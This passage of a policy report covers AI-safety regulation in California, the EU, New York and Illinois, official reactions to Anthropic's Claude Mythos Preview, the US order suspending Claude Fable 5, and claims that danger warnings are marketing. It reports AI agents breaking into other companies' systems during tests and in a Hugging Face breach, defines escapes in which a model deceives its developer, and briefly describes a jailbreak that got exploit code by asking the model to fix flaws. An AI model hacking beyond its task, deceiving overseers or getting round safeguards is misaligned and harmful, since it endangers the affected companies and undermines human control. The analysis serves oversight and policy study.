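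The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, an escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and did so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a hacking test might not qualify. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

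### What the European Union requires

A developer's duties under the EU's AI Act also don't depend on whether it rates its model High. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

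Much of the evidence stays with the developer until somebody asks for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must keep technical documentation up to date so that they can provide it "upon request" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around its release, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must assess four dangers, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

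Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to test it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Under the Act, corrective measures can go as far as restricting or withdrawing a model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

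| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the main duties | Training compute and revenue | Training compute |
| What the developer must publish or send | Framework, report on each model, risk summaries, incident reports | Notice of the model, incident reports, other documents on request |
| What officials must examine | Incident reports | Nothing at a fixed time |
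| What officials may ask for | Documents and answers, by subpoena | Documents, information and access to the model |
| What officials may order | Nothing directly; they must go to court | Corrective measures, up to withdrawal |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The fines also differ in scale. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover, and a smaller share for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

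### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, follows California's law in requiring developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report. It sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, where officials will have the standing task of overseeing AI developers and will publish a yearly report. The office will not license models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

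Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach by requiring annual audits from 2028, whether or not a model has been in the news. An auditor would easily notice a missing risk tier. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to settle, because the auditor would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant and might defer to the company. Much would depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### The Commission's first requests

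On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach and praised the "good collaboration", according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both developers had told the Commission before they told the public, and that officials were considering whether to follow up "more formally".

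They did so on or shortly before 26 August, less than four weeks after gaining the power. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protected their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they gave to outside evaluators
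- what they did with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitored the use of a model after its release

These questions resemble the ones Nikki Teran asked about ChatGPT agent a year earlier, but developers now have a legal duty to answer. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

Reports disagree about how many companies received the safety questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that requests on safety, security and training had gone to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received a separate set of requests about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out companies with which it was already in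 close contact.

She did not name any recipients until October, when she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate, Euronews reported, as cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hardwareluxx added that the Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision, and had not disclosed which it used for these two. The Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

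The Commission may also face an argument about its authority. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened in tests. Experts told Euronews that the Act therefore did not apply, but a Commission official said it could if a model escaped from its test and affected the EU market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-October that lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach. If the Act does not cover such tests, it is weakest when a developer is working with the most dangerous versions of its model, before adding safeguards.

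The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness, because the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In a legal analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concluded that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

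### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that rely on developers' consent, have examined labelled models most directly. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that would, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. The British institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biology safeguards.

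These testers tried to break the protections, which no filing rule obliges an official to do. They were still working weeks after the press had moved on from the July label. However, they need the developer to give them access, and the developer can limit what they see. In July 2026, Swissinfo noted, the Commission was still negotiating how it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, although the EU's cybersecurity agency already had access. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests for information and access would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported.

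### Whether a legal duty replaces attention

Supporters of these laws can argue that they make scrutiny independent of the news. A developer still has to publish a report on the tenth model labeled High, even if journalists ignore the label. The copyright requests of August 2026 are the best evidence for this view, because the Commission could notice a missing form without a scandal. According to Euractiv, it wrote to developers that had not published a required form about their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

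Safety has gone differently so far. The February 2026 accusation, about safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, led to no known official action. In July OpenAI's agents misbehaved in public view. California's attorney general announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. In Brussels, too, the first safety requests came weeks after the breaches.

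This sequence doesn't prove that officials follow the headlines. A break-in does damage, so even an official who ignored newspapers would have more reason to investigate it than a disputed sentence in a framework. The Commission also could not have sent binding requests before August. A clearer test would be whether an official asks for the evidence behind a High label when there has been no incident and no watchdog campaign. No such case is publicly known. Governments have also reacted strongly without a statute requiring it, as they did in the emergency meetings over Claude Mythos Preview.

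Officials' time is also limited. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported the figure. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 212 pages, according to thezvi. If 30 developers each sent the office four reports of that length a year, the 40 safety staff would have 25,440 pages to read, or 636 each. They could read that much, but rerunning even a few of the tests in each report would take far longer. The office therefore has to choose which models to examine closely, and both headlines and habit can influence that choice.

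A subpoena can also produce very little. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesman told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

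Filing reports can become routine, just as labels can. A developer that has to report on every model will write a template, and an official who has read five similar reports will skim the sixth. NASA waived its launch constraint six times in a row, even though it was a stricter check than any in these laws. An official could guard against this by asking each developer what has changed since its last report and by picking some models at random for testing.

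## Claude Mythos Preview: how governments, banks and the press reacted, and for how long

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and could severely damage economies, public safety and national security.

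Software maintainers had already repaired the three examples that Anthropic described:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

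For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check it against the code to confirm that it has not changed since April.

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

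The announcement did not mention a risk tier such as ASL-3, so most people first encountered the warning as a decision to withhold a product, supported by examples, rather than as a label.

### Ninety-three days of official action

The table lists the main official reactions, from the day of the announcement to the Bank of England's account of its work three months later.

| Date | Day | Who acted | What they did | New obligations |
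|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Called in the heads of large banks | None known |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada | Met banks and financial firms | None known |
| 15 April | 8 | UK ministers | Open letter to business leaders | None |
| 21 April | 14 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Letter to operators of essential services | None beyond existing duties |
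| 15 May | 38 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Joint statement to financial firms | None |
| 2 June | 56 | White House | Executive order | For federal agencies |
| 12 June | 66 | US Commerce Department | Export controls on two newer Anthropic models | A licence before any foreign national could use them |
| 25 June | 79 | UK Parliament's Treasury Committee | Letters to three public bodies | None |
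| 9 July | 93 | Governor of the Bank of England | Reply to the committee | None |

Officials reacted quickly, but in the first weeks they mostly warned others. The two actions that imposed new obligations came in June, after the first wave of headlines.

### Washington calls in the banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with bank chief executives on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Regulators class all the banks involved as important to the stability of the financial system. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

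The speed of the response is less remarkable given that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Anthropic had also discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before it told the public, so the government had already had time to consider the warning.

Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). In a separate interview quoted by Bloomberg, he said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic did not mention any such agreement in its announcement, and said that a wider release would depend on better safeguards. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear how far Anthropic withheld the model on its own initiative.

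The White House took eight weeks to turn this concern into policy. By early May it was considering rules for the release of new models. Politico published a leaked draft of an order on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House invited AI executives to a signing and then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

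The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name Anthropic or Mythos. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model", whereas developers assign the High and ASL-3 labels themselves.

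Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

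### Letters and supervision in London

In Britain, the warning reached far more organizations. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), the technology secretary and the security minister asked every business leader to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a government-backed security certificate, follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and join its early-warning service. The ministers said the government already recommended the same measures against ordinary attacks.

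The letter also cited evidence from outside Anthropic. The government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and, according to the ministers, found it "substantially more capable" at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. Six days later, Ofcom's Natalie Black told operators of essential services that the institute had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). The two letters may refer to different parts of the evaluation, but they give different impressions of how much had changed.

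Black told the operators to assess the risks and act on them, and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress. Her letter had more force than the ministers' because it went to companies with existing legal duties.

Financial supervisors took the same approach. In May, the FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that firms should, among other things, repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, check the software they buy, and make sure their directors understand the risks. They noted in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", so they were applying existing rules to the new danger.

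Some of the Bank's work began before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew about Mythos. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected the Treasury Committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden dated the letter 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement. The committee published it on 16 April, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) appeared that day. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, mentioned Mythos in the accompanying press release, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, so a reader could easily have taken the Bank's simulations for a response to the model.

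The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on weaknesses that Mythos had found, and Anthropic agreed (according to *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS).

### The press has second thoughts

On 20 May, six weeks after the announcement, Reuters reported in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that security specialists were much less alarmed than governments. The specialists accepted that the model was an advance but doubted that it would immediately make new kinds of attack possible. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers".

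The gap arose because the announcement was new to finance ministers but fairly familiar to security engineers. One researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that specialists had been using AI to find more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years". Their main difficulty was checking and fixing the flaws without breaking anything. People also disputed whether the announcement exaggerated the danger.

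Reuters also said the publicity around Project Glasswing carried the subject beyond the security world, where it "amplified both the perceived threat and the company's stature". Official interest did not fall after the report. The executive order came 13 days later, and Parliament put questions to the Bank in late June.

New events helped keep attention on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities in April. On 11 May, Google announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale, the first case of its kind. The April warning alone therefore can't explain how long the official response lasted.

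### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

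Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an order. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, described a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

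The order resulted from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. In one case, the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Amazon engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June and that the models went offline within hours. Amazon's cloud business was one of the Glasswing launch partners, which Anthropic had chosen to help it find dangers.

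Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak had exposed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get the order lifted, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had tried the old and new safeguards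 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic was right, the government had reacted very strongly to a minor finding. In its defense, the government could not know on 12 June that the finding was minor, and a precautionary order follows the same reasoning as a precautionary label. That defense is weaker because government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and consulting them and Anthropic for a few days might have settled the question. The executive order had called for a process of this kind ten days earlier, but its 60-day deadline had not passed.

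The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. In return, Anthropic:

- trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests
- promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
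- agreed to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks
- began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He never publicly explained what had been wrong with the model in enough detail for outsiders to check. According to DW, the conditions in his letter lifting the controls included proactively detecting security risks.

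The planned scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first measure. Unlike a label such as High, such a score would let officials tell a small problem from a large one. The order also set a precedent. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models.

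### What was still running in the summer

On 25 June the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026) asked the Bank about the danger, and the committee wrote the same day to the FCA and the NCSC. Bailey (2026) answered on 9 July with a seven-page letter, which shows how much of the April reaction had turned into work:

- An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had brought firms and security agencies together in May and issued guidance in June.
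- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had used three scenarios to examine how AI attacks and defences might develop.
- The Bank planned a consultation on managing cyber risk and intended its system-wide stress tests to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once.
- A G7 group of cyber experts, which the Bank chairs with the US Treasury, planned to expand its work on AI.

Several items were still plans, and Bailey could not disclose what supervisors had learned about individual firms. So outsiders can see that the Bank was still paying attention, but not whether any bank had become safer. The letter was more measured than the early headlines. Bailey wrote that success in a test environment did not prove that a model could attack a well-defended target, and that organizations so far seemed to have used these models mainly to find and fix flaws. But he did not expect those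 limits to last, and the Bank had told firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of existing threats.

By 22 May, Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software alone. Bailey warned that if firms had to patch their systems much more often, they might make mistakes that caused outages even without an attack. Supervisors therefore had a reason to stay involved even if the feared attacks never came.

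Bailey appeared before the committee on 14 July for a hearing on the Bank's financial stability reports. By then the British and allied cyber agencies had said these abilities would arrive in "months, not years", according to UK Finance, the banking trade body. Project Glasswing ran as a separate programme until 6 October, when Anthropic moved its members into an expanded scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. Between April and October, restricted access went from an emergency measure to an ordinary part of Anthropic's business.

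### Why this warning got through

No hearing or order is known to have followed the 2025 biology labels or the High cybersecurity label for GPT-5.3-Codex. Mythos came two months after GPT-5.3-Codex and also raised cybersecurity risks, so the type of risk was not what made it stand out.

The most visible difference was that Anthropic withheld the model. A company that releases a High model asks readers to believe both that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's decision in April was easier to understand and, at least in the short term, cost it sales. It also left every bank and government outside Glasswing to work out how to get access.

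Anthropic also described specific flaws in named software, which maintainers could examine and fix. Someone running Linux servers could act on the Mythos warning the same day, while few readers of a biology label could do anything comparable.

Banks were also well placed to respond to the warning because they already had supervisors with legal powers, regular meetings and rules on cyber resilience. Powell and Bailey knew whom to call and what to ask. No industry was as well placed to respond to the warning that a chatbot might help a novice grow a virus.

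One case is not enough to tell which of these features mattered most, and the order against Fable 5 makes it harder. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and a public release, yet it drew the harshest official action of the period because an outside company had reported a way around those safeguards. The government had also been fighting Anthropic in court that spring over the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's sources said the April bank meeting had nothing to do with that dispute. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the June order, but the lack of an explanation for the order made that possibility hard to rule out.

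GPT-5.5 is a small test of whether attention fades with repetition. Bailey treated it as a second model with the same kind of ability, yet Reuters reported that Mythos dominated the national security debate and that GPT-5.5 did so only "to some extent". Habituation would predict that difference. But by the time of their joint statement in May, British authorities were addressing frontier models as a class without naming any, so they no longer needed to write a separate letter about a second model.

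## The charge that danger warnings are marketing, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Many critics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview said OpenAI had done the same in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 and refused to release most of it. If AI companies' warnings are advertising, a journalist or official who ignores the tenth one is reasonably distrusting a seller, and repetition has little to do with it.

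### What OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model with a technical paper, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

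The post was more tentative than people now remember. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could rebuild the model. It did not write that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, noted at the time that this phrase had spread through the news coverage.

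OpenAI released the model in four stages over nine months. Parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are a rough measure of its size.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes of model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the staged release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
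| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From May, selected partners could study the larger versions before their public release. Their results mostly confirmed that the model could do what OpenAI had feared. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

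Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that OpenAI had monitored forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some users discussing misuse of GPT-2, but did not find the misuse itself. These users showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had caused the discussion, so the warning may have briefly advertised the model to the people it was about. They also cautioned that they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

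In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk.

Withholding the model had probably not prevented much either. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two of the people who rebuilt it had published their version. One of them, Vanya Cohen, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own text generator in stages, praised the gradual approach but doubted that the fanfare was warranted. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's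 policy director, answered that the field would eventually need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start producing them.

Critics accused OpenAI of hype almost immediately. The digital rights group EFF faulted the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In March 2019, *OpenAI's GPT-2*, a KDnuggets article by a former OpenAI intern, discussed claims that the company wanted publicity, though the intern admitted he had been "pretty shocked" by how good the model's text was.

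Seven years later, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI had called the model too dangerous, then distributed it, "and nothing happened" except more curiosity about OpenAI. Her summary leaves out the doubts in the original post and the evidence that the model could fool readers. But it is fair to say that OpenAI drew a great deal of attention to a harm it never observed.

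### Criti-hype

Some critics now call such warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay to criticize academics and journalists, not companies. He defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. His complaint was that these writers accept a company's wildest claims and present them as frightening instead of hopeful. They "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes", he wrote, and some win research grants for it.

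Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a sceptic about its dangers, recommended the essay for describing work that magnifies a technology's "imagined dangers" (LeCun, 2023). By October 2026, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, was using "criti-hype" for something the companies themselves do, "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

The new meaning carries a different accusation. A professor who repeats a start-up's claims is credulous, whereas a company that exaggerates the danger of its own product is deceiving people, or at least benefiting from their fear. The word also doesn't help in deciding whether a particular claim is exaggerated. That requires separating four arguments that critics often conflate, because evidence against one may not refute the others.

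### Fear as a selling point

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, makes the simplest accusation. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, he summarized the history since 2019 as "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that three people credited on the GPT-2 post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic, and that the company's valuation had risen sharply after the Mythos warning.

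Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a company seeking a trillion-dollar stock market listing needs investors to believe its technology is immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than the ability to end civilization. A technology that can do that, he jokes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He does not accuse anyone of lying, since on this view the warnings help the sale whether or not the people who issue them intend it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers for a listing, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported.

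The most quoted version of this charge came from a competitor, Sam Altman. About two weeks after the Mythos announcement, he said on a podcast that Anthropic's approach was "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb, announcing it, and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He suggested that some people had long wanted to keep AI in a few hands and that fear was an effective way to justify that.

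Altman's own record complicates his accusation against Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that he had signed a letter about the threat of human extinction from AI and told Congress that the technology needed regulation. In 2023 he said, "We face existential risk." Even in the interview where he criticized Anthropic, he conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would have to be released in different ways, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, which is close to what he had mocked. The price he cited was also misleading because, although Anthropic charged for later use of the model, it had offered the organizations in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in free usage.

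The usual reply is that withholding a model costs money. It does, but the cost was limited because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If a model of this class would have added $10 billion a year in sales, the delay would have cost about $1.7 billion in sales, and less in profit. A company worth $300 billion would gain about as much from a 0.6% rise in its valuation. It could therefore gain more than it lost by waiting, even if it lost every sale it might have made in those weeks.

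That arithmetic shows only that the scheme could make money. Nobody has shown that the warning raised Anthropic's valuation, and revenue growth was another obvious reason for it to rise. The company's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement, which would have impressed investors even without the warning.

The sequence Marcus describes also doesn't show whether the warning was caution or marketing, because Anthropic had announced that sequence in advance. In April it wrote that it hoped to release models of this class once it had adequate safeguards, and in June it released one with new safeguards. A company that issued the warning only as marketing would have done the same. The two explanations differ over whether the safeguards worked, which can be tested. In the dispute over Fable 5 that month, Anthropic reported that the US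 Commerce Department's testing centre had found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### Rules that would burden rivals

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of politically motivated "fear-mongering." He argues that the company wants regulation to sideline its competitors, and Daily Sabah reported that LeCun has made similar arguments. Economists call using regulation this way regulatory capture. If the government decides that a technology is very dangerous, it may trust only a few large companies with it, and the cost of complying may drive out small ones.

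LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But that doesn't refute his criticism, just as a company's commercial interest doesn't prove that its danger warnings are marketing.

Events after April give this accusation little support. The June executive order relied on voluntary cooperation. The only measure that restricted AI companies' products, the export controls, applied to Anthropic's own two models. California's earlier law, SB 53, places its main duties on the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic and spares start-ups.

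None of this shows what Anthropic hoped for, since a plan can fail. Supporters of the theory can also point out that large companies can gain an advantage without a new law. Project Glasswing gave early access to large companies such as Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, while a small security firm outside the programme had to wait.

Critics who call the warnings manipulative also disagree about their purpose. Sacks thinks they are meant to bring regulation. A writer in The Independent thought they prepare the ground for "a request for more money and regulatory slackening", so that the companies can build benevolent systems before someone else builds bad ones. If frightening statements count as lobbying both when governments add rules and when they remove them, no outcome could disprove the accusation. Testing it would mean comparing a company's public statements with the specific clauses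 it asks for in private, and checking whether those clauses would burden others more than the company itself.

In his New York Times essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the columnist and computer scientist Cal Newport argues that voluntary risk assessment before release should become mandatory, and that the government should "call the bluff" of companies that boast about how destructive their products are. This would force insincere companies to stop boasting and do little harm to sincere ones.

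### Attention taken from present harms

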